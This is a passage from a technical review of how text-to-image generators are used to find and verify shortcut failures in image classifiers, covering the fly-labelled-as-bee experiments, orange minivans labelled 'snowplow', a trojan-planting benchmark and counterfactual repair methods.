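The nine bees are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The four fence errors out of 30 just miss the usual 5% threshold, and the two bee errors among Google's photographs could easily be chance. The Google results are stronger when combined, because every error in both searches fell in the half with the added words, and the probability of that happening by chance is 0.25 × 0.056, or about 0.014. For the crayfish alone, combining DALL-E 2 and Google gives a probability of about 0.003. The effect of the net is therefore very unlikely to be peculiar to Imagen. The effect of the flower is clear with DALL-E 2 and plausible but unproven on photographs.

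The Stable Diffusion counts are harder to use because Wiles and colleagues report them only as failures, which may include any wrong label. The rise from 4 to 16 is good evidence that nets cause errors, though perhaps not the fence error, but the rise from 1 to 2 is not evidence of an effect.

Thirty images were also too few to reliably detect an error as rare as the original one. If the classifier had labelled DALL-E 2's flies on flowers as bees at Imagen's rate of 0.72%, the chance of seeing even one such error in 30 images would have been about one in five, and a 95% chance would have required about 415 images. The repeat worked because DALL-E 2's rate was 30%, about forty times Imagen's, with the same classifier and nearly the same wording. The direction of the effect carried over, but its size depended heavily on the generator.

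The number of correct answers changed much less than the number of "bee" labels. The classifier recognized 18 of DALL-E 2's 30 plain flies and 14 of its 30 flies on flowers, a drop that chance alone would produce about one time in five. Twelve of the plain flies had also been mislabeled, though none as "bee", so the flower seems mainly to have changed which wrong label the classifier gave. The DALL-E 2 result therefore shows that flowers make this classifier more likely to answer "bee", but not that they make it fail on flies more often.

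### Is it a fly?

Fisher's test compares labels, so it can't rule out that DALL-E 2 sometimes drew a bee when asked for a fly on a flower. If five of the nine DALL-E 2 pictures actually showed bees, the classifier would have been right about those five, and the p-value for the other four would be about 0.05 instead of 0.001. Wiles and colleagues print some of the pictures but don't report how many show a fly, which a person could check in about a minute.

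Photographs have a similar problem. Many hoverflies, which are true flies, feed on flowers and have the yellow and black stripes of a bee or wasp. A search for "fly on flower" will return some of them, and a classifier that calls them bees may be responding to the stripes.

For Imagen, the best evidence comes from other classifiers. Wiles and colleagues repeated the fly experiment with two vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares. Both are better classifiers than the ResNet-50.

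| Classifier | Plain flies labelled "bee" | Flies on flowers labelled "bee" | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497-fold |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.0002% | 0.023% | 114-fold |
| ViT-B/8 | 0.0002% | 0.0027% | 13.5-fold |

Wiles and colleagues take this to mean that the transformers share the bias but have it less strongly. The table also helps show whether Imagen was drawing bees. If 0.72% of the flower pictures had shown a real bee, a good classifier should have labelled nearly all of those "bee", giving a rate close to 0.72%. ViT-B/8's rate was 0.0027%, about 270 times lower, so pictures of real bees can account for only a small part of the ResNet-50's errors. This bound is approximate because Wiles and colleagues didn't count an image as a failure if "fly" was among the classifier's top three answers. The transformers may have kept "fly" in second place for some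 real bees, but they would have had to do so for almost all of them to explain the 270-fold gap.

Testing ViT-B/8 can't show that the flower causes the ResNet-50's error, because the ResNet-50 may be responding to a bee-like body that Imagen draws with the flower.

### A hundred photographs at a time

Wiles and colleagues also ran a larger check on Google images, using 36 more pairs of a class and a wrong label that their search had found. For each pair, they downloaded the first 100 results with and without the added words and classified them with five ResNet-50s trained from different random starting points. For six of the pairs, the classifiers gave some photographs the expected wrong label, and in all six they did so more often with the added words. The table compares four of these pairs with the results on Imagen's images.

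| Class and wrong label | Added words | Imagen, plain | Imagen, added | Google, plain | Google, added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| robin, "hummingbird" | it is flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 1.10% | 10.31% |
| lighthouse, "submarine" | on a small island at the horizon | 0.041% | 12.5% | 0.38% | 2.68% |
| chameleon, "agama" | holding a stick, orange and white | 0.15% | 1.01% | 1.70% | 4.35% |
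| lighter, "candle" | a flame coming out of it | 5.37% | 41.67% | 0.65% | 2.63% |

The rate at which robins were classified as "hummingbird" rose more than 2,000-fold with flight on Imagen's images and about ninefold on photographs. Most of that difference comes from the lower starting rate on Imagen's images, because flying robins were classified as "hummingbird" at similar rates in both. A generator that draws very typical robins exaggerates the increase, although its rate for flying robins is about right.

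In the other 30 pairs, none of the photographs got the expected wrong label, with or without the added words. Wiles and colleagues think there were too few images for the errors to appear. That is a good explanation for an error that occurs 0.5% of the time, since 100 photographs would more often than not include no such error. But 12 of the 30 pairs had error rates of at least 3% on Imagen's images, and at 3% the chance of finding none in 100 is below 5%. The classifier gave the label "ping-pong ball" to 75% of Imagen's images of white envelopes with a red dot, the highest rate, and "Maltese dog" to 42% of its images of fluffy white feather boas.

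One possible reason is that Google returned ordinary envelopes, since a search engine may ignore the red dot in the query. Another is that the five ResNet-50s tested on the Google images don't share a quirk of the one that Imagen's images were meant to fool. A third is that Imagen drew red dots and feathers in a way that no photograph shows. These 12 findings are the most likely generator artifacts in the paper, and testing a few dozen suitable photographs of each object could settle most of them.

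### Do failures carry over to other classifiers?

Wiles and colleagues also collected failures in bulk. They took captions of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a set that is difficult for classifiers, generated up to a thousand images per caption, and kept those that a classifier got wrong. This gave 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. They then tested other networks on these images.

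A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random start, failed on 78% of the first set. The figure for the transformer was 77%. Three larger networks with extra training on ImageNet-21K, a much bigger photograph collection, failed on 39% to 53% of the ResNet-50's failures and on 50% to 61% of the transformer's.

The best of the larger networks had the right class among its top three answers for 61% of the ResNet-50's failures, and most of those images presumably show what they should. So at most about 39% of the collection can be bad images, and probably much less, because some of the remaining failures must be mistakes that the networks share.

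If bad images caused most of the shared failures, any two networks would tend to fail on the same images. Wiles and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks agree in their errors, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance, with 100% meaning perfect agreement. Three ResNets of different sizes agreed with one another at 50% to 53%, but with a large vision transformer at only 20% to 26%. All the networks were tested on the same images, so the extra agreement among the ResNets must come from the classifiers.

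Another check used ImageNet's training photographs. A picture of a mushroom held in a hand had been misclassified as a snail, and the ten training photographs most similar to it all showed snails, with skin and grass in view. The most similar training photographs of mushrooms showed neither skin nor grass. This makes a shortcut plausible, but the similarity measure came from a vision transformer that had itself misclassified the picture. A network that classifies a picture as a snail will usually also place it near snails, whatever caused the error, so the hand could be irrelevant.

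The same caution applies to retraining a classifier on its failures. When Wiles and colleagues added some of the transformer's failures to its training data, its accuracy on other failures from the same collection rose from about 6% to 88%, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. Imagen generated both sets of failures, so the transformer may have learned to handle Imagen's style. Photographs of mushrooms in hands would be needed to show that it now recognizes real ones.

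### A minivan in the snow

Metzen and colleagues' method, PromptAttack, searches for failures without starting from a known one. A person lists the properties that might matter and the values each can take. For minivans, they chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, which makes 18,720 combinations. Generating 16 images for each would take about 300,000 images, so they tested 1,230 combinations, chosen so that every combination of values for any three properties occurs at least once. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and labelled them with five ImageNet classifiers.

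One of the strongest prompts was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest", which led to the label "snowplow". Changing only one property at a time didn't fool a ViT-B/16, but when all the properties were changed, it labelled 300 of 1,000 images "snowplow". Metzen and colleagues suggest this may be because snowplows are often orange and often stand in snow, and a rear view hides the front, where the missing plow would show that the vehicle is a minivan.

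Of 400 images generated from this prompt, the older network VGG16 labelled 25% as "snowplow", while the newer ConvNeXt-B labelled 1% that way. Metzen and colleagues conclude that out-of-class images didn't cause VGG16's errors, because ConvNeXt-B labelled the same pictures correctly. Their argument is sound and resembles the one about ViT-B/8 and the flies.

They then used CLIP to find the photographs in LAION-5B that best matched the prompt, filtered them by hand, and kept 16. VGG16 labelled 8 of them "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B labelled 6 that way. So the association holds on photographs, but the 25-fold gap between the two classifiers nearly disappears.

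Sixteen photographs leave a lot of room for chance. The 95% range for 8 out of 16 is 25% to 75%, and for 6 out of 16 it is 15% to 65%, so VGG16 could still be several times worse. But chance can't reconcile 6 out of 16 with a true rate of 1%, which would produce six or more errors less than once in a hundred million tries. ConvNeXt-B does much worse on these photographs than on the generated images, and there are several possible reasons:

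- The search picked the prompt because it worked on some of the classifiers. It was the strongest "snowplow" prompt for VGG16 and both transformers, while the strongest one for ConvNeXt-B asked for a front view of a huge purple minivan in a snowy field. This exaggerates the gap on generated images.
- Stable Diffusion's minivans may be too clean and typical, especially since Metzen and colleagues gave the word "minivan" extra weight. A good classifier can recognize a textbook minivan in any weather but may struggle with one that has a roof rack and is half covered in snow.
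- The photographs may be unusual in their own way. An orange van in a snowy forest may well belong to a road crew and have warning lights or equipment like a snowplow's. Filtering by hand removes pictures that don't show a minivan, but it wouldn't necessarily remove these.

Metzen and colleagues report no control figures for photographs of minivans without snow, so it's unclear how many of the errors are due to the snow. Still, someone choosing a classifier for a snowy region would have concluded from the generated images that ConvNeXt-B is almost immune, and the photographs suggest otherwise. Tests on generated images can therefore miss a classifier's real weaknesses as well as indicate ones it doesn't have.

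Over a whole test set, errors on generated images may be a better guide to errors on photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) compares the two for classifiers trained only on generated images. The two error rates were closely related within each generator, and for one, Qwen Image, the error on generated images accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs. This was true even though a neural network could easily tell the generated images from the photographs. But these are overall error rates, and the relationship may not hold for a narrow failure, such as one on orange minivans in snow.

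### The words may not carry over

To repeat a finding on photographs, someone has to search for matching ones, usually with the words of the prompt. This fails if the generator didn't draw what the words mean. The prompt that pushed a ResNet50 most strongly toward "police van" put a minivan in front of a "lightning house", which Stable Diffusion usually drew as a well-lit scene without lightning. Photographs of minivans under lightning wouldn't test that finding. Likewise, Metzen and colleagues noticed that many images generated from a prompt for people in the background contained no people.

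The generator may also add objects to a scene. Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues ran a similar search with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a classifier that only had to decide whether a picture shows a dog. In *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* (2024), they point out that the generator tended to add sunglasses at the beach and an umbrella in the rain. In one of their examples, the classifier didn't recognize a dog in a rainy garden. A repeat with photographs of wet dogs would probably test the effect of rain without the umbrella.

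Le Coz and colleagues discard every image that CLIP doesn't match to its own prompt among all 1,032 they use. This removes dogs of the wrong colour, but it doesn't remove rainy pictures for containing an umbrella, because the umbrella doesn't make them fit the word "rain" any less. They also found that PromptAttack's method of selecting combinations is hardly better than random selection at finding weak spots, so the minivan search may have missed worse cases.

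### Reading a grid of generators and classifiers

All of these repeats fit into a grid, with sources of images along one side and classifiers along the other. Each cell holds a failure rate. The pattern matters more than any single cell:

| Which classifiers fail | On which images | Likeliest explanation | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One generator's | The classifier is sensitive to something this generator draws | A quirk that never occurs in photographs |
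| One | Several generators' and photographs | A shortcut of that classifier | A real weakness with the wrong name |
| All | One generator's | Bad images | A rare feature that only this generator draws and no classifier handles |
| All | Several generators' and photographs | A shortcut that the classifiers share | Ambiguous classes, or sources that all misread the prompt |

The fly finding mostly fits the second row. The ResNet-50 has a far higher rate than the transformers, the effect appears with DALL-E 2, and the Google photographs show the same tendency. The minivan finding seemed to fit the first row on generated images but was closer to the fourth on photographs.

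If one classifier gives a generated image its intended label, that is evidence that the image is good, because a network is unlikely to label a picture "minivan" when it shows something else. It isn't proof, because Dunn and colleagues' judges rejected some images that a classifier had labeled as intended. The evidence is stronger if the classifier was trained on different photographs.

Failure by every classifier is harder to interpret. In the earlier invented example, with 20 out-of-class images and 49 genuine failures, suppose a second classifier also fails on all 20 out-of-class images. If it failed on 5% of valid images, independently of the first classifier, it would fail on only about 2 of the 49, and out-of-class images would make up 89% of the joint failures. But mistakes do carry over between classifiers. If the second classifier failed on 78% of the genuine failures, as with the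 two ResNet-50s, the out-of-class share would be about 34%. At 39%, the lowest figure for the larger networks, it would be about half. Joint failure therefore makes it more likely that an image is out of class, but how much more depends on how alike the classifiers are.

Differences between classifiers can show up even when the images are poor. In a second experiment, Metzen and colleagues searched descriptions of people for prompts that led two classifiers to rate "ape" above "homo", ImageNet-21K's class for humans. One classifier made this mistake most often when the prompt described old African men, the other when it described young Arab women. Because the pattern changes with the classifier, the generator alone can't explain it. But the images of the worst group looked very similar to one another and didn't represent it well, so Metzen and colleagues think the error concerns a narrower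 group than the prompt describes. They report no check on photographs, which a fairness audit would need.

### Prompts that fool every classifier

In *Natural Language Induced Adversarial Images*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) found prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, whose images fooled almost every classifier tested. They wrote a template with slots for attributes such as number, colour, clothing, gesture and weather, and filled the slots using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm starts with 20 random prompts for each of ten animals, recombines words from the most successful ones, and occasionally changes a word at random. A prompt scores well if the classifier gets its images wrong but CLIP still rates them as similar to "a photo of a cat", or whichever animal was requested.

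The most successful prompts tended to ask for two green animals, stretching, wearing clothes, in fog. A ResNet101 misclassified 84.7% of the images from these prompts, compared with 36.5% for prompts with random words and 4.1% for plain prompts. Images made to fool one classifier also fooled the others. Zhu and colleagues tested three sets of 100 images on up to twelve networks, and the error rates ranged from 72% to 99%.

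The set made to fool a ConvNeXt is the most suspicious, because it fooled the ConvNeXt 77% of the time and a vision transformer 88% of the time. If the search had exploited a weakness specific to the ConvNeXt, that network should have done worst. The images seem to be either hard for any classifier or just bad images.

Human ratings suggest that the images are difficult rather than bad. Ten volunteers rated how clearly the images showed the animal, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.1 with the CLIP score in the search and 3.3 without it. A search based only on errors therefore drifts towards images that don't show the animal, and adding the CLIP score mostly prevents this. But the volunteers rated different images from those that fooled the twelve networks.

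Zhu and colleagues also repeated the finding on photographs. They collected 50 photographs from Google for descriptions like "a horse in a foggy day" and, as a control, 50 for descriptions with random words. The ResNet101 got 42% of the first group wrong and 14% of the second, a difference that would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries. So fog and stretching make animals harder for this classifier to recognize in photographs too. But fog also hides part of the animal, so people might do worse on these pictures as well, in which case "shortcut" would be the wrong word.

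The prompts found with Midjourney caused errors on 93% of Midjourney's images, 78% of DALL-E 2's, 73% of Stable Diffusion's and 63% of DALL-E 3's. The classifier and the prompts were the same throughout, so the 30-point spread comes from the generators. Without an error rate for random words with the other generators, it is hard to say how much of DALL-E 3's 63% is due to the search.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) ran the same kind of search with a newer generator, Z-Image, and again found prompts that caused errors on more than 84% of the images. The paper then tested networks that, like CLIP, match images to text. CLIP labelled only 38% of the images correctly, while SigLIP2, a newer network of this kind, did better on nearly all of the paper's difficult image sets. Any picture that SigLIP2 labels correctly is probably valid, so CLIP's errors on those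 pictures probably come from CLIP rather than the generator.

CLIP mislabels most of these images, which is a problem for the method because the search relies on CLIP to keep the animal in the picture. CLIP's rough score for how well an image matches "a photo of a cat" may still be useful when its choice among ten animals is poor. But its errors make it an unreliable check on whether the images are valid, and the other searches that use CLIP to filter images have the same weakness.

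### Repeats that are not independent

Agreement among Imagen, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent generators, because all three learned from captioned images on the web. If most web pictures of insects on flowers show bees, all three may make their flies look like bees. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion also rely on CLIP to represent the prompt, so they may make the same errors in representing it.

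Generators also fail on much the same combinations of concepts as classifiers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FailureAtlas*, searched for the smallest combinations of concepts that an image generator gets wrong. They found more than 247,000 such errors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator used in the minivan experiment, and linked them to a lack of training images. Classifiers are also weakest on combinations that rarely occur in training. A search for rare failures therefore leads to the prompts where the generator is least reliable, and a second generator with similar training data is probably unreliable on them too.

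A newer generator isn't automatically a better check on a finding, given the narrower coverage that Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured. In a test with planted errors, PromptAttack worked much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 than with versions 2 and 2.1, which often leaked the colour requested for a car into the background. A finding may therefore fail to repeat in version 2.1 because the colour leaked.

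*GenSyn10* (2026) shows how to set up a cleaner comparison. Its dataset contains small images in ten classes from several recent generators, plus images from another, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, that are kept out of the training set. Every generator gets prompts built the same way, and all images are shrunk to the same size by the same steps, so differences between them come mostly from the generators. The same design would suit the fly experiment, with many more than 30 images per generator.

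Nearly all the classifiers in these experiments learned from ImageNet and may share its link between bees and flowers, so their agreement on "bee" doesn't show whether a picture is bad. The networks with extra training on ImageNet-21K are somewhat more independent, and they made fewer of the same mistakes.

Photographs are the most independent source, but a search engine or CLIP usually selects them, and both depend on captions from the same web. People settle for these partly because of the computation involved. Le Coz and colleagues note that the original fly experiment needed 80 of Google's specialized AI chips because the error was so rare on Imagen's images. The snowplow error is more common, occurring in more than a third of the photographs for every classifier tested. Photographing an orange minivan from behind in front of a forest, once in winter and once in summer, would test for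 it better than any generator or search engine can.

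## Tests on classifiers with a shortcut planted in advance

A photograph of an orange minivan in the snow can confirm an association that a search has reported, but it can't show how many the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of what an ordinary classifier has learned. Researchers therefore plant an association by training a classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a particular feature appears, then check whether the search finds that feature. They call the planted association a trojan, a term from computer security, where the worry is that an attacker might hide one in a network.

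When researchers plant a trojan in a classifier, they can count the planted associations that a search misses. In principle they can also count false finds, which are associations that the search reports but the classifier doesn't have. A generator artifact is usually either a false find or a real association under the wrong name. False finds are harder to count than misses, because the classifier also has all the associations it learned from its photographs. If a search for what triggers "goose" turns up a pond, for example, the classifier may well have learned that association from them. The cleanest test would be to run the same tool on two copies of the classifier, one with the trojan and one without, and compare the results.

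### Twelve trojans in a ResNet50

Casper and colleagues built a test of this kind in 2023. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and continued its training for two passes through the photographs, after tampering with a small share of them. The triggers are things that most people would recognize, and the wrong answers come from a random draw among the thousand classes, so nobody could guess that a fork should produce "cicada". There are three types of trojan:

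- For a patch trojan, a program pastes a small picture at a random place in a photograph and changes the label. It also varies the colours, adds noise and blurs the edges, so that the network can't simply learn to respond to a sharp border.
- For a style trojan, a program redraws the whole photograph in the texture of something else, such as elephant skin, and changes the label.
- For a natural-feature trojan, the photograph stays as it is. A separate network picks out photographs that already contain a fork, for example, and only the label changes.

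The success rate in the table is the share of test images with the trigger to which the network gave the planted answer.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Planted answer | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
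| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

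For the trojans that work on only one class, Casper and colleagues also put the trigger into pictures of other classes and left those labels correct. The network therefore had to learn the combination of a strawberry and a red wolf, which is closer to the case where a traffic light matters only next to a bee.

Each patch or style trojan used one tampered photograph in 3,000, or about 430 of ImageNet's 1.28 million. Each natural-feature trojan used about twice as many but worked less than half as often. A pasted smiley looks much the same every time, but a fork in a photograph can be any size or partly hidden, and the network that detects forks makes mistakes. The ResNet50's accuracy on untouched photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

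### Nine tools and a thousand people

Casper and colleagues then ran nine tools that create pictures meant to reveal what triggers a given answer. None of the tools had access to the tampered photographs. Each made 100 pictures per trojan and kept the 10 that scored best by its own measure.

| Tool | What it searches over | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TABOR | The pixels of a trigger, with penalties on its size | Among the worst |
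| Feature visualization with frequencies (two versions) | Wave patterns that add up to a whole image | Among the worst |
| Feature visualization with a small drawing network, aimed at inner neurons | The drawing network's weights | In between |
| The same, aimed at the output for the wrong class | The drawing network's weights | Among the best |
| Adversarial patch | The pixels of a patch | In between |
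| The GAN attack of 2021 | BigGAN's internal numbers | Among the best |
| Fine-tuned generator | The generator's own weights | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | A collection of natural images | Among the best |

To score the tools, they recruited 1,000 people, 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine tools at once. For each trojan, people chose which of eight triggers the pictures most resembled. The seven wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

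On average, no tool led people to the right answer more than half the time, and none worked well on the style trojans. That makes sense for tools that make patches, since a patch can't cover a whole image, but feature visualizations, which can, also did poorly.

Comparing the adversarial patch with the GAN attack isolates the generator's effect fairly well. Both methods create a patch meant to make the classifier give the wrong answer in many photographs, and the main difference is that the first searches over pixels and the second over BigGAN's internal numbers. The GAN attack did better on average. Since the planted shortcuts were known, the generator evidently did more to help people see what the classifier had learned than to mislead them.

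This benefit doesn't require a generator trained on photographs. One of the best tools draws its pictures with a small network that was not trained on photographs and tends to produce smooth shapes. Much of BigGAN's advantage may therefore come from ruling out speckle, which requires far less information about images than BigGAN has learned. SNAFUE, also among the best, uses natural images, although BigGAN helps choose them.

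Casper and colleagues found that the best tool varied from trojan to trojan and was hard to predict. Even the GAN attack and its fine-tuned variant made visibly different pictures and succeeded on different trojans. The researchers attribute this to each tool enforcing its own prior, a built-in preference for some pictures over others. They conclude that people should combine tools instead of looking for a "silver bullet".

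The explanation fits how the tools work. BigGAN was trained to generate the ImageNet classes, which include "strawberry". Casper and colleagues chose natural features that are not ImageNet classes, such as forks, so BigGAN can only have learned forks from pictures of other things, such as plates of food. SNAFUE can produce a realistic fork if its collection contains one, but it can overlook a feature that is there, as it did with two of the four planted patches.

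The evidence for combining tools is weaker. The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. The survey tested only the full set of nine tools, several of them nearly useless, so a well-chosen pair might have done better. The results also call for caution because Casper and colleagues developed three of the four best tools and designed the benchmark. Its triggers are easy to recognize, which probably favors tools that draw recognizable things. They announced a competition based on the benchmark, which should help show whether their tools stay ahead when other people do the tuning.

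The benchmark also tested 16 feature-attribution methods. Their task was much easier, because the patch was already in the images and they only had to highlight it. Most had trouble beating a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time, beat it consistently. So a method isn't more reliable just because it works on the real image without a generator.

### What eight options hide

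Multiple choice allows objective scoring of 1,000 people's answers, but it can make a failed tool look successful, because a picture can look more like a green star than like the seven alternatives without resembling one closely. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with TABOR, whose pictures were essentially noise, and with some of the style trojans.

Chance alone is a smaller problem. If 100 people guess at random, 20 or more will be right about 2% of the time. The nine tools and twelve trojans give 108 scores, so two or three would reach 20% even if everyone guessed at random. But people who see greenish noise don't guess at random, and they may pick the green option 40 times out of 100 (an invented figure).

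An easy control would be to show people the pictures made for one trojan with the answer options for another. If as many people pick the clownfish after seeing the noise made for "bullfrog" as after seeing the noise made for "albatross", the pictures contain no information about the trigger.

For studying generator artifacts, the survey's larger gap is that it can't detect when a tool points people to a wrong feature. The right answer was always among the options, and there was no option for "none of these". Suppose the GAN attack produced ten pictures of a red fruit with seeds, on a branch, against a blue sky. People would choose the strawberry and the tool would get full marks, although someone without the options might have reported blue sky. Researchers have no such list in practice, so a tool's survey score is an upper estimate of how often it would lead them to the right feature.

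Combining tools makes this worse, because nine tools that favor different features will suggest more features in total, and more of them will be wrong. The survey records only whether people identify the right one. Free-text answers would reveal the wrong ones, as would running the same survey on a class without a trojan, where any confident description that doesn't match something in the training photographs is probably a false find.

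### One set of errors, three versions of the generator

Metzen and colleagues planted errors without any training, which let them repeat a search many times at little cost. They used CLIP to decide whether a picture is more similar to the text "an image of a car" or to "an image of a truck". To plant an error for red vans in a forest, they added three more texts: "An image of a red car", "An image of a car with forest background" and "An image of a van". Only the lowest of the three similarities counts, so a picture has to match all three descriptions. The classifier answers "truck" if

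$$e^{100\,\phi_{\text{truck}}}+e^{100\,\phi_{\text{planted}}}>e^{100\,\phi_{\text{car}}}$$

where each φ is a similarity and φ with the subscript "planted" is the lowest of the three. Because of the factor of 100, small differences matter. In an invented example, a picture has a similarity of 0.25 to "car" and 0.22 to "truck". If the planted similarity is 0.26, its term is 2.7 times as large as the one for "car", and the classifier wrongly answers "truck". If it is 0.24, the two terms on the left add up to only 0.42 times the term for "car", and the answer is correct.

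Metzen and colleagues used the 100 combinations of colour, background and body type from their earlier test and planted an error in 20 of them, one at a time. PromptAttack then generated pictures of all 100 combinations and ranked them by how badly the classifier did. A perfect search puts the planted combination first, while a random order would put it at about 50 on average. The rank also shows how many false finds a researcher working down the list would look into first, which is four if the planted combination comes fifth. Some of these may be near misses, such as a red SUV in a forest, which could partly trigger the planted error.

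Stable Diffusion 1.5 did much better than versions 2 and 2.1 with the same classifier, planted errors and search. Because the errors were planted, any drop in their rank is a failure of the generator, whereas most comparisons between generators can't separate such failures from real differences in what the generators reveal.

The pictures suggest why. Besides leaking the requested colour into the background, versions 2 and 2.1 sometimes coloured only part of the car and left the rest white, especially with vans. If the prompt is for a red van in a forest and the picture shows a mostly white van in front of reddish trees, it doesn't match the planted descriptions very well, so the classifier correctly answers "car" and the search misses the error.

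Image quality mattered much less. PromptAttack still worked well when Stable Diffusion removed the noise in only 5 steps instead of the usual 20, although the pictures looked considerably worse. This is a reason to choose a generator for this kind of search by how faithfully it follows prompts, which is measurable, rather than by how realistic its pictures look.

The test may still overstate the advantage of version 1.5. The planted errors depend on how CLIP represents a red car, and version 1.5 processes its prompts with a text encoder from the original CLIP, whereas the later versions use a separately trained replacement. The generator and the classifier may represent "red" similarly partly because both draw on CLIP. Planting the same errors in a classifier unrelated to CLIP would help settle this.

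### Counterfactual methods on known shortcuts

The trojan benchmark didn't include methods that make visual counterfactuals. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested several of them on classifiers with a known shortcut. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. They measured whether the edits help to repair the classifier:

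1. A counterfactual method edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A "teacher" decides whether the image really belongs to the new class. In most experiments the teacher is another classifier, trained on data without the shortcut, though a person can also do it.
3. If the class hasn't really changed, the edited image goes into the training data with its old label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set.

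For example, some of the classifiers had to tell smiling from unsmiling faces in photographs where a copyright tag was usually darker if the person smiled. If an edit darkens the tag and the classifier switches to "smiling", the edit has exposed the shortcut. It also supplies a training image in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

The score is the average accuracy over four groups, one for each combination of the two classes with and without the misleading cue. A classifier that relies only on the cue gets two groups entirely right and two entirely wrong, so it scores 50%. The score measures discovery only indirectly, because a method could expose the shortcut in a few images without producing enough of them to repair the classifier.

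Bender and colleagues changed only the counterfactual method. The table covers three of their tasks. In one, the classifier must judge the brightness of a small square but can use the brightness of the background instead. In another, it must find cancer in tissue images but can use the colour cast from the hospital's equipment. The row for random variations comes from a control in which the same diffusion model alters the images without influence from the classifier.

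| Source of the added images | Smiles with a copyright tag | Squares | Tissue from two hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original classifier) | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Random variations | 63.1% | 54.9% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 79.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 62.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 60.6% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| SCE | 79.6% | 94.5% | 78.7% |

On the squares, the result depends almost entirely on the method. All the classifiers started with the same shortcut, and SCE nearly eliminated it, while ACE and DiME had no success against it. On the copyright tag, however, ACE did as well as SCE. ACE is designed to change as few pixels as possible, which suits a small tag in the corner and probably prevents it from changing a whole background. Bender and colleagues list a bias towards features that take up few pixels among the weaknesses of the older methods.

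On the smiles, DiME and FastDiME did no better than the control, in which the diffusion model made random variations on its own, so there is little sign that steering by the classifier contributed anything there. Without that control, a rise from 51% to 62% would look like a modest success.

SCE first trains a copy of the target classifier that responds more smoothly to small changes, then uses the copy to steer the edits. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), which introduced SCE, reports that without the smoothing the method changes the classifier's answer only about 2% of the time. The target classifier therefore guides the edits only indirectly, as in the edits towards "bee", where an auxiliary classifier may have added the flowers. But Bender and colleagues also show that SCE changed the background or the copyright tag before the classifier was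 repaired, and the square or the mouth afterwards. The edits changed with the classifier, as expected if they reflect what it has learned.

### The same method on five shortcuts

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared this repair method with four others on five datasets. Every dataset except the follicles had only 1,000 images for training and validation, 98% of which fit the shortcut. The last column shows what share of the gap to 100% the repair with SCE closed.

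| Task | Shortcut | Where it came from | Before | After | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | Artificial images | 51.1% | 94.5% | 89% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | Added to photographs | 51.3% | 79.6% | 58% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colour cast | Natural, strengthened by selection | 55.3% | 78.7% | 52% |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | Natural, unchanged | 72.5% | 83.9% | 41% |
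| Blond hair | Gender | Natural, strengthened by selection | 72.7% | 79.1% | 23% |

The study can't serve as an independent replication. Both authors also worked on the 2025 paper, and the scores after repair match that paper's to the decimal on all five tasks, so they appear to come from the same runs. The starting score for the follicles is 65.9% in the 2025 paper and 72.5% in the 2026 study, which reduces the apparent gain from 18 points to about 11.

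The 2026 study adds variants in which the cue misleads in only one of the two classes. The repair still worked well on the squares, the smiles and the hair. On the tissue images, average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy on the worst of the four groups fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The same method had removed about half of the gap on the symmetric version, so success with one arrangement of a shortcut doesn't guarantee success with another.

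Delzer and Bender also tried to find the shortcuts without a generator, by computing attribution maps for all the images and grouping similar maps together. In four of the nine test settings, they couldn't get usable groups. Gender was particularly hard, because the clues to it are spread over hair, make-up and the shape of the face. Even where the grouping worked, it often took a lot of tuning, and they doubt that someone who didn't already know about the shortcut could have done it. The same problem affects any search that is tuned until a planted shortcut appears, because the person tuning it uses their knowledge of the shortcut to decide when to stop.

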